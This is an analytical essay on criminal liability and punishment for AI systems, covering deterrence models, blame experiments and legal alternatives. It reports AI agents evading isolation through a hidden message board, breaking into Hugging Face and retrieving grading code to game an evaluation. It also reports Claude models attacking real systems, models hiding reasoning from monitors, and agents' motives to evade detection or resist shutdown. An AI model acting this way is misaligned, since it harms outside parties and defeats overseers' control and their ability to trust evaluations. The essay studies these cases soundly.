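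This shows that punishing an AI would deter somebody, but damages or a fine imposed on the owner would do so more accurately, because they can be proportionate to the harm. Destroying an AI costs its owner whatever the AI is worth, regardless of how much harm it did. The owner of a cheap script that killed several students would lose little, while the owner of a valuable trading system might lose it over a single illegal order. An owner who has kept a backup may lose almost nothing. And since nobody could have foreseen a Hard AI Crime, developers can't learn from either kind of penalty what they should have done differently. They can only test more widely or release less. So it is hard to see what deterrence punishing the AI would add.

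Engineers could try to make the AI itself care about penalties. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents do not value money or freedom by default, and that giving them these interests could backfire. An agent that values its own money has a conflict of interest with its user, and one that values its freedom has a reason to resist shutdown.

### Sanctions as costs

Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, propose a way to deter an AI without blaming it. Their example is a trading agent whose only goal is profit. It learns to place large orders that it will cancel before anyone can fill them, a form of market manipulation called spoofing. The agent manipulates the market intentionally, because manipulation is its means to a profit. But it responds only to reasons that affect its payoff and not to moral ones, so Nerantzi and Sartor think it lacks the capacity for blame,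 as a small child does. They would leave criminal law unchanged for humans and create a separate regime for machines, with deterrence as its only aim.

The idea comes from the economist Gary Becker, who modelled criminals as people who weigh the expected gain from a crime against the expected penalty. Critics object that real offenders rarely calculate like this, and that it is wrong to treat people merely as instruments of deterrence. Nerantzi and Sartor reply that neither objection applies to a machine that is built to calculate and has no moral rights. Their *machina economica* predicts the possible outcomes of each action, values them in a single unit that includes financial gains and losses, and picks the action with the highest expected value. They focus on a version that counts only its user's interests, which partly avoids the problem of conflicting interests because the agent need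 not have a financial interest of its own.

In Abbott and Sarch's worked example, undetected market manipulation is worth 10 units to the AI agent. If detected, the agent loses 2 units in reputation, and it estimates a 20% chance of detection. Lawful trading is worth 2 units either way. The agent therefore manipulates the market unless the law adds a sanction of 100 units.

| Action | Value if detected (20%) | Value if undetected (80%) | Expected value |
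|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, no sanction | 8 | 10 | 9.6 |
| Manipulation, sanction of 100 | −92 | 10 | −10.4 |
| Lawful trading | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The sanction must exceed both the harm to victims and the gain from the crime, because the aim is to stop the conduct altogether. Ordinary damages only make the offender pay for the harm, so a breach may still be worthwhile if it is profitable enough. But Nerantzi and Sartor don't want the sanction to be infinite, because breaking the law is sometimes justified, for example in an emergency, and the authorities may blame the wrong agent.

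With these numbers, any sanction above 38 would be enough, but the result depends heavily on the agent's estimate of the risk of detection. Even with a sanction of 100, manipulation again has the better expected result once the agent puts that risk below about 8%. The agent can therefore improve its expected result either by trading lawfully or by becoming harder to catch. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, cite experiments in which penalising a model's visible reasoning made that reasoning harder to monitor. This is only an analogy, because those penalties were applied during training and the model did not predict them as it would a fine, but it suggests that evasion is a serious risk.

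A simpler option is to forbid the agent to spoof at all. Nerantzi and Sartor call an agent with such overriding constraints a *machina legalis* and agree that it is feasible. They prefer sanctions partly because one mechanism can then handle both profit and compliance, and partly because private law sometimes lets people break a contract and pay damages. They also suggest a hybrid that forbids homicide absolutely and attaches heavy sanctions to lesser crimes. For crimes, a simple prohibition seems better because it doesn't depend on the chance of detection. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) discusses a related alternative, based on Hart's "internal point of view", in which the agent treats the law as a standard to follow. In theory, such an agent would comply even without the threat of a sanction.

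Much of the burden under Nerantzi and Sartor's scheme would fall on humans. Users might have to pay civil sanctions regardless of fault, and deployers would have a duty to install a compliance mechanism. The Max Planck Institute's project likewise concludes that only humans can be punished, for omitting such a mechanism or delegating carelessly. Nerantzi and Sartor acknowledge that their sanction is not strictly a punishment and that the machines it would suit are still rare. Today's language-model agents generally have no explicit utility function to which a developer could add a fine. The proposal is a reasonable basis for regulating some trading systems, but it doesn't support convicting an AI.

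### Desert and condemnation

Abbott and Sarch think that punishing an AI cannot be unfair to it. The desert constraint rests partly on Kant's principle that it is wrong to use people merely as a means. An AI without experiences or well-being isn't protected by this principle, so a state could punish it to deter others without wronging it. The Eligibility Challenge is a separate objection about whether a program can be culpable.

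This argument, the main one for punishing AI, fails if the AI is conscious. Abbott and Sarch concede in a footnote that the case would be different if AIs could feel pleasure and pain, as many animals can. It would be unfair to make animals suffer terribly to deter others, though perhaps less unfair than doing this to humans. If an AI were conscious, it would be much harder to defend holding it strictly liable for offences or destroying it to frighten its developers. But a conscious AI would also have something to lose, so its sentence would more clearly be a punishment. Abbott and Sarch set conscious machines aside, but a legislature could not do so as easily because there is no agreed test for consciousness.

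Part of Antony Duff's objection to strict liability still applies even if the AI cannot suffer from being labelled a wrongdoer. Duff also calls it a perversion of criminal law to criminalise conduct that nobody alleges to be wrong. When a court convicts a defendant, it tells the public that the defendant did wrong. If the Harvard shopper is just a defective product, that message is false. So the AI's inability to suffer from the label would not be enough to justify strict liability, and Abbott and Sarch still need their account of culpability.

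### Satisfaction for victims

The legal scholar Christina Mulligan argues that taking revenge on robots may be necessary to give their victims psychological satisfaction. Abbott and Sarch add that a conviction could reaffirm the victims' rights. If blaming robots is widespread and the law does not condemn them, the law may also lose legitimacy. Experiments are needed to find out whether people do blame AI in this way.

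Abbott and Sarch see several problems with this argument. Satisfying a demand for revenge could encourage mob justice, and as the philosopher David Lewis observed, an unjust demand for blood is still unjust even if it is prudent to meet it. Violence against robots might also make people crueller to each other. And if the victims' satisfaction depends on believing that the machine is guilty, the state would be comforting them with a belief that it may know to be false.

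John Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, expects that as robots cause more harm, people will more often want to punish somebody when nobody deserves it. He worries that they may then turn on scapegoats or lose confidence in the law, but he also sees an opportunity for those who would like the law to abandon retribution. Steven Kraaijeveld (2020), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, replies that the desire for retribution cannot justify punishment when nobody is to blame. He argues that people should learn to control that desire, as they should control their implicit biases.

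Kraaijeveld is right about justification, but people may act on unjustified desires, so his argument doesn't refute Danaher's prediction. Neither argument is a good reason to convict an AI. If the AI isn't culpable, convicting it makes it a scapegoat, though this is less harmful than scapegoating an innocent engineer.

### Whether it would be punishment at all

Abbott and Sarch use Hart's definition of punishment, which has five elements:

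- It involves pain or other consequences normally considered unpleasant.
- It is for an offence against legal rules.
- It falls on an actual or supposed offender for that offence.
- Human beings other than the offender administer it intentionally.
- The authority that imposes it belongs to the legal system whose rules the offender broke.

H. L. A. Hart set five conditions for punishment, and the first is that it must involve pain or other consequences normally considered unpleasant. A legislature could satisfy the other four by making AI legally capable of committing crimes. The first is harder to satisfy, because nothing is unpleasant for an AI without consciousness. Abbott and Sarch reply that the consequences need only be *normally* unpleasant. The Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik wanted to go to prison for political reasons, but prison was still a punishment. This comparison is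 weak, because prison is normally unpleasant for humans and Breivik was an exception, whereas deletion is not normally unpleasant for AIs.

Abbott and Sarch next reply that punishment might only need to set back the offender's interests, whether or not the offender feels it. The philosopher Philippa Foot held that things can be good or bad for a plant depending on what it needs to live and reproduce. An AI also has functions, so destroying it might be bad for it in this minimal sense. Joel Feinberg disagreed, arguing that real interests require desires and aims, which require at least rudimentary cognition. Abbott and Sarch leave the question open, but Foot's theory helps them less than they suggest. Foot was describing living things, whose good need not depend on anyone else's needs. A shopping program's functions come from what its users want, and so do a lawnmower's. If such functions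 are enough for an interest, a lawnmower could be punished too.

Abbott and Sarch's perhaps stronger reply is to separate conviction from punishment. A court could convict an AI, and so condemn what it did, even if no sentence could count as punishing it. People who had agreed in advance to take responsibility for the AI might then bear the sentence. This avoids the problem with Hart's definition, but a conviction alone does very little, since a public inquiry could establish what happened and condemn it without a defendant. Punishing people in the AI's place would also need a justification.

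### Innocent owners and identical copies

Punishing an AI can also harm innocent people who own it or depend on it. Mulligan gives the example of an owner who loses a robot that is unique, or very expensive compared with the harm it caused. Abbott and Sarch call this spillover and reply that most punishment causes it. Corporate fines hurt shareholders, and imprisoning parents hurts their children. They suggest reprogramming an AI instead of destroying it, or requiring a fund to be set up in advance to pay any penalties.

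Abbott and Sarch also suggest that spillover may be less of a concern in Hard AI Crimes, because the AI may have little connection to innocent individuals. The opposite seems true in the Harvard case, where the owner and users all took reasonable care, so any harm that spills over to them falls on innocent people.

Spillover also depends on which AI is the defendant. In July 2026, agents running on one internal OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 took part in the attack. A prosecutor could charge each running instance or the model they all ran on.

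Charging the instances would separate the 700 that attacked from the 500 or so that didn't. But an instance may no longer exist by the time of trial, and deleting it would not change how the next one behaves. Charging the model would address the source of the behaviour, but it would also condemn the instances that didn't attack. If the model were public, withdrawing it would affect everyone using it for lawful work. If people had downloaded it, a court could not destroy every copy. Retraining might work, but a regulator could order that without a conviction.

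Agents that create other agents make this harder. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an AI for a report on market trends. The AI creates several subordinate agents, which copy protected material on a large scale. If AI could commit crimes, a court would have to decide whether the agents were separate offenders or parts of one. Companies rarely raise this problem, because registration gives each one a name and a legal identity. A legislature could register AI systems too, but that would create a new kind of legal person.

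### The costs of a new legal person

A state can only charge an AI with a crime if the AI has some legal personality. This idea is unpopular, and more than 150 experts signed a letter against it after a 2017 European Parliament report suggested that the European Commission consider "electronic personality" for robots. Abbott and Sarch note that an AI's legal personality could consist only of duties. But this would be hard to maintain in a criminal court, because an AI that cannot own anything cannot pay a fine, and a fair trial requires someone who can present a defence and appeal. The AI would need some rights from the start, or people would need to exercise them on its behalf.

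Abbott and Sarch worry most about what they call rights creep, the tendency of rights to accumulate. In 1933 Justice Brandeis warned that corporations with too many rights could dominate the state. The US Supreme Court has since protected corporate spending on political speech and recognised a company's religious claim. AI companies would have a motive to seek similar rights for their products. Convictions might also encourage people to see AI as human and trust it too much. And if courts convict machines based on invented mental states, the public may lose trust in criminal law.

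These drawbacks are speculative, and Abbott and Sarch don't try to measure them. But even if they are small, there is enough reason to reject punishing AI for now, because it offers few benefits that other measures cannot provide and would require new rules on mens rea and voluntary acts for a kind of crime that may be very rare.

### New offences and the Responsible Person

Abbott and Sarch's first alternative is an AI Abuse Act, which would criminalise malicious or reckless uses of AI, and perhaps also failures to design, test and monitor it responsibly. The Act would cover careless people but not most Hard AI Crimes, so they add the Responsible Person, a person or company that the law designates to answer for an AI.

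One version requires registration and makes it a crime to operate a potentially harmful AI without a Responsible Person, like driving without a licence. But even a simple program can unexpectedly cause harm, so almost every AI might need registering. Abbott and Sarch therefore lean towards a default rule. For a commercial product, the Responsible Person would be the manufacturer or supplier. Otherwise it would be the owner, or if there is no owner, the developer, and then the user. If a company has to name an individual, it should be an executive, so that the company can't use a junior employee as a scapegoat.

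The Responsible Person would also be liable when the AI, if it were human, would share criminal liability with someone else. Without this rule, the developer of an agent that runs a fraud could avoid liability by blaming the stranger who lent it a bank account. Abbott and Sarch fear that sophisticated developers would build machines that rely on such co-conspirators. The rule makes sense if the developer failed to supervise the agent, since the stranger's guilt doesn't excuse that failure. It would be much harsher if the developer had taken every reasonable precaution.

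Abbott and Sarch prefer to punish the Responsible Person only for negligently or recklessly breaching duties set out in statute. They have serious reservations about strict liability. Krook is more willing to use it for users and hired workers when the risks are common knowledge, and for developers when an AI causes public harm. Creating statutory duties in advance narrows the responsibility gap but doesn't close it. If the law required the Harvard shopper's supplier to review unusual purchases and the supplier failed to do so, there would be somebody to convict. But if the supplier did everything the law required and the students still died, nobody could be convicted, and Abbott and Sarch's scheme would have to leave the case to civil law.

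The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar approach for self-driving cars. A company must take responsibility for how an authorised car drives itself, and the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the driving while the system is in control. If the car runs a red light, regulators can fine the company, require changes or suspend the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false information, and the offence is more serious if this leads to a death or serious injury. The Act is more lenient than Abbott and Sarch's proposal, because it mostly treats bad driving by the car as a regulatory matter and reserves criminal liability for the company's own misconduct. Cars are also easier to regulate, because they already need registration and regulators can compare them with a careful and competent human driver. There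 is no equally clear standard for an agent that can do almost anything on a computer.

### Compensation

Abbott and Sarch's other main alternative is civil liability, which they generally prefer to criminal liability for harm caused by AI. It also has gaps, because a negligence claim requires carelessness and a product liability claim may fail if the AI is a service or has no provable defect. A legislature could make the Responsible Person strictly liable for damages, which is less troubling than strict criminal liability because it doesn't condemn anyone as a criminal.

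It could also set up a compensation fund. Abbott and Sarch model this on the US vaccine injury programme, which uses a tax on vaccines to compensate injured people without requiring proof of fault. Owners, developers or users of AI would pay a similar tax, and the families of the Harvard students could claim even if everyone had been careful. But a flat tax would do little to deter carelessness, since careless developers would pay the same as careful ones. The fund would work better if it charged more for systems with a bad safety record, as car insurers do with drivers.

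## What experiments and real incidents show

One argument for punishing AI is that a conviction would satisfy victims and keep the law from losing legitimacy. This argument only works if people blame AI. Experiments suggest that many do, but that they don't expect punishing it to achieve much.

### The fertiliser experiments

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 people in the United States a short story in which Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields, uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with AI that could make its own decisions. In half of the versions, Jarvis knew about the pollution. The weather also varied. In half of all the versions, many people fell seriously ill because the season was very dry, and in the other half nobody did because it rained heavily. Each participant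 read one of the twelve versions and gave ratings from 1 to 7.

Participants judged the action about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. Blame depended most on whether Jarvis knew, which accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, while the type of agent accounted for about 4%. The company got roughly as much blame as the human. The robot generally got somewhat less, but still more than the midpoint of the scale when it knew.

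Participants also rated the three agents' mental states similarly. When the story said that Jarvis knew about the pollution, they agreed that Jarvis knew but tended to disagree that Jarvis wanted to pollute the water. In legal terms, they attributed knowledge but not purpose to both the robot and the human. Stuart and Kneer's preprint also lists a question about whether Jarvis polluted the water intentionally, but the published version omits it.

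The result for knowledge is limited because the story told participants what Jarvis knew, whereas a jury would have to work this out from evidence. The experiment shows that people are comfortable saying that a robot knew something, but it does not show that they would infer this from a record of what the robot did.

Stuart and Kneer also checked whether participants were speaking loosely. They offered four wordings: Jarvis "knew", Jarvis "knew" in scare quotes, Jarvis "had information" and Jarvis "was aware". If participants thought a robot only knows things in a manner of speaking, they should have preferred the weaker wordings for the robot, but they didn't. However, participants rated each wording separately and could agree with all four, so this is only moderate evidence that they meant "knew" literally. Other work that Stuart and Kneer cite is mixed. In experiments by Malle and colleagues,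 60–70% of participants were comfortable blaming artificial agents, but when Banks asked people directly whether a particular robot had a mind, about 60% said no.

In a follow-up with 347 people, *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) varied what the robot could understand. In every version, the robot was aware of a 20% chance that the fertiliser would pollute the groundwater, and used it anyway. The simplest robot had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". A more advanced robot had those concepts too, could converse, and could form hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most advanced also had something like emotions, and had learned "distress" by associating it with a low battery.

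Participants rated the simplest robot much less reckless and less blameworthy than the other two, which scored about the same. This result fits the legal analysis of the Harvard Automated Shopper, in which a prosecutor would have to show that the program had registered the danger. A robot with no concept of health can store the 20% figure without being aware that anybody might get hurt.

Kneer and Stuart conclude that people start to blame a machine once it has a "theory of mind", meaning some understanding of human mental life. Their data don't show this, because the more advanced robot also gained the concepts of pollution and health, which might have been enough to make people blame it. They also measured recklessness by asking only whether the robot knew that it was putting people's health at risk, whereas the legal definition also requires the risk to be unjustifiable.

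### Whether blame moves away from humans

If blaming an AI leads people to blame its owner less, convicting AI systems would help companies escape responsibility. Kneer and Stuart think their results support this worry. Participants judged the farming company more reckless, and its conduct more wrong, when it used the simplest robot than when it used a more advanced one. So people might judge a company more leniently if its system is sophisticated.

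The evidence is weak. The difference in blame itself narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). There is also a simpler explanation. Putting a robot with no concept of human health in charge of chemicals is more careless, so participants may have been judging the company's choice of robot without moving any blame to the machine.

Stuart and Kneer's earlier experiment points in the opposite direction. Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, whereas people usually blame humans more for worse outcomes. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people want a human to answer for the harm. If so, the public would be least interested in convicting an AI when there are victims whom a conviction might satisfy. But the effect was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when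 it didn't. The follow-up, with almost the same story, found no significant effect of the outcome on how much people blamed the robot.

### The wish to punish AI

Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, review the research on punishing AI and call it "scant". The main work is by Lima and colleagues, who asked about serious harms in war and medicine. Participants held the AI moderately responsible and said they wanted to punish it. But they were largely unwilling to let an AI own assets or have independence, which Lima and colleagues consider preconditions for punishment. They also doubted that punishment would work as retribution or stop the AI from repeating its mistake, and thought the only purpose it might serve was reform.

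Reforming an AI means retraining or repairing it, so some of the wish to punish AI may be a wish to have it fixed. That can't be the whole explanation, because people also punish computers when the punishment achieves nothing. In an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra, a program split money unfairly with participants, who gave up part of their own reward so that the program would get less. They later recognised that money means nothing to a computer.

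Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which the law's response to harm by AI leaves victims and the public dissatisfied. They want experiments on which harms make people want punishment and on whether people would accept deletion as a punishment. It is also unclear whether punishing the developer would satisfy people who blame the AI. For Abbott and Sarch's argument, the most useful experiment would test whether convicting the AI satisfies victims more than fining the company or awarding compensation. If it doesn't, victims' satisfaction is no longer a reason to convict the AI instead.

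Both fertiliser studies came out before ChatGPT, when participants mostly had to imagine an AI that could talk and make decisions. Daily use of chatbots since then could have made AI seem more like a person or made its limits more obvious. The ratings from 2021 are therefore a poor guide to what a jury would think in 2026.

Even good data on public opinion could only support a claim about legitimacy, because a widespread belief that an AI is guilty may affect trust in the courts but can't make the AI guilty. Medieval courts tried animals, and public approval of the verdicts didn't make the animals culpable. Lay judgments would matter more directly if a legislature allowed courts to convict AI, because jurors would then decide what the defendant knew. The experiments suggest that defence lawyers would have trouble persuading jurors that a machine can't know anything.

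### The break-in at Hugging Face

In 2019 Abbott and Sarch knew of no high-profile Hard AI Crime. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. This was a high-profile AI crime in Abbott and Sarch's sense, because it would be a crime if a person did it. It was a Hard AI Crime only if no identifiable person was criminally culpable.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other but communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answer keys. OpenAI described a related incident on 19 July, in a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026). Five agents built on other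 agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

The agents may have acted on purpose even though their motive sounds almost innocent. A student who breaks into a school office to read the marking scheme still breaks in on purpose. If METR is right about the motive, getting into Hugging Face was a means of finding out about the scoring, not a side effect. The test for purpose also depends on whether the agents would have adjusted their conduct to get in. Hundreds of agents joined the attack, and some built on what others had done, which suggests that they would have. This is better evidence than Gervais and Nay's server experiment, in which the experimenters chose the goal. OpenAI set the evaluation, but nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

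A prosecutor would still have to show that the agents knew they had no permission. An agent told to hack something in a test might mistake a real company for part of the exercise. METR's finding is also about the main motive of a large group, but many agents on the message board didn't join the attack, and those that did may not all have understood what they were joining.

### Whether OpenAI was at fault

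On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Eight other states had filed coordinated suits in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, compare these to the states' earlier claims against Meta. The October suits also accuse OpenAI of failing to control systems capable of deception and unauthorised cyberattacks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits From Multiple States Over Claims ChatGPT Harms Children* (2026).

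California's allegation is plausible. Anyone who tests how well agents can hack should expect that they might hack something outside the test, even if it would have been hard to predict that they would organise on a message board and attack this particular company. That risk is an obvious reason to isolate the agents, so OpenAI will find it difficult to say that it had never considered it. In the Harvard case, by contrast, nobody had any reason to think about radioactive parcels.

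But California could prove all of this without showing that anyone committed a crime. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intentional access to a computer without authorisation. An engineer who carelessly let the agents out did not intentionally access Hugging Face, and neither did a manager who saw the danger and ignored it. Unless the facts fit some other offence, the break-in could be a Hard AI Crime even though humans were at fault.

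Abbott and Sarch's premise may therefore no longer hold, but the break-in does not make a strong case for punishing AI, because the gap it reveals is in the law for people who run agents. Hacking law has no offence for negligently or recklessly running an agent that hacks, and a legislature could create one with something like Abbott and Sarch's AI Abuse Act.

### Claude and the simulation that wasn't

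Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026 in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide their actions.

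Anthropic's report uses "recklessly" to assess its models' behaviour, not to make a legal finding. A court would first ask whether the models were aware of the risk. Suppose a security consultant's employer sends her to break into what it says is a training house, and she finds fresh food in the fridge. She is reckless if she thinks somebody may really live there and carries on, but negligent at most if she mistakenly decides the food was staged for the exercise.

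"Discounting" the evidence could mean that the models recognised a real chance that the systems belonged to somebody and continued regardless, or that they noticed the signs and wrongly concluded that everything was fake. A court would need to know which happened in each incident. The models' written reasoning might help, although it may not fully explain what produced their behaviour. The lack of concealment helps the defence a little, since people who think they are doing something wrong often try to hide it.

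If the consultant had broken into a real family's house, most people would blame the employer who gave her the wrong address. They would likewise blame whoever set up a test of hacking ability with a live internet connection and told the models that nothing in it was real. That mistake probably isn't a crime, so these incidents might technically be Hard AI Crimes too, but they don't look much like cases where only an AI could be blamed.

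### ChatGPT and the Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured several others at Florida State University. A year later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors reviewed ChatGPT's conversations with the alleged gunman, Phoenix Ikner. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder", according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). Florida law treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, so in ordinary terms Uthmeier was calling ChatGPT an accomplice.

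According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available on the internet and had not encouraged the crime. It also said that after the shooting it had identified an account believed to be Ikner's and passed the information to the police. In a separate private lawsuit, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (2026).

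Uthmeier's comparison of ChatGPT to a person assumes something a prosecutor would have to prove, that whoever answered Ikner's questions understood what they were leading up to. A person who answered them without realising this would not be an accomplice to murder. If Ikner revealed a plan and ChatGPT kept helping, it may have had knowledge, but complicity normally requires purpose, and factual answers are poor evidence of that.

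Even if ChatGPT had the mens rea of an accomplice, this would not make OpenAI guilty, because respondeat superior covers employees and ChatGPT is not an employee. Uthmeier has acknowledged that he is in "uncharted territory", according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026).

The subpoenas suggest a more conventional approach. Fortune (2026) reported that prosecutors asked for OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm others, and for its policies on reporting crimes. These could show what people at OpenAI knew about the danger and what they decided to do about it. Such evidence might support a charge based on recklessness or negligence, but it would fall far short of proving murder.

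The investigation targets OpenAI, not ChatGPT. It was still open in September 2026, with no reported charges against the company or its staff. Florida also filed a civil suit against OpenAI on 1 June. A federal judge sent that case back to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. In late September the state asked for an order to stop OpenAI developing new models, according to Walker and Lotz (2026) in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*.

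### Florida's proposed penalties

On 8 September 2026 Florida's attorney general, Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies "when their chatbots break the law". According to Reynolds (2026), in *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes*, a company that owns, controls or distributes an AI product would be liable if the product participates in a crime. The proposal targets companies with "practical control" over a system's design, training, deployment and safety settings. They could face large fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and suspension of their business in Florida. Legislators can't consider a bill until March 2027 unless the governor or legislature calls a special session.

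This proposal resembles Abbott and Sarch's Responsible Person, since it designates somebody to answer for the AI and doesn't require the AI to be guilty of anything. The main difference is that Abbott and Sarch would generally require negligence or recklessness, while the proposal, as Reynolds describes it, doesn't. Liability would then depend on the meaning of "participates". A chatbot that tells a burglar when a shop closes has arguably participated in the burglary, and no developer could prevent that without making the chatbot refuse ordinary questions. A narrower law could require companies to have a reasonable system for responding when users reveal plans for violence, and punish those that recklessly fail to have one.

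Uthmeier's two positions are also hard to reconcile in theory, though not in politics. The attorney general says a person in ChatGPT's place would face a murder charge, but the proposal penalizes only companies. This fits Stuart and Kneer's suggestion that people look for a human to hold responsible once there are victims.
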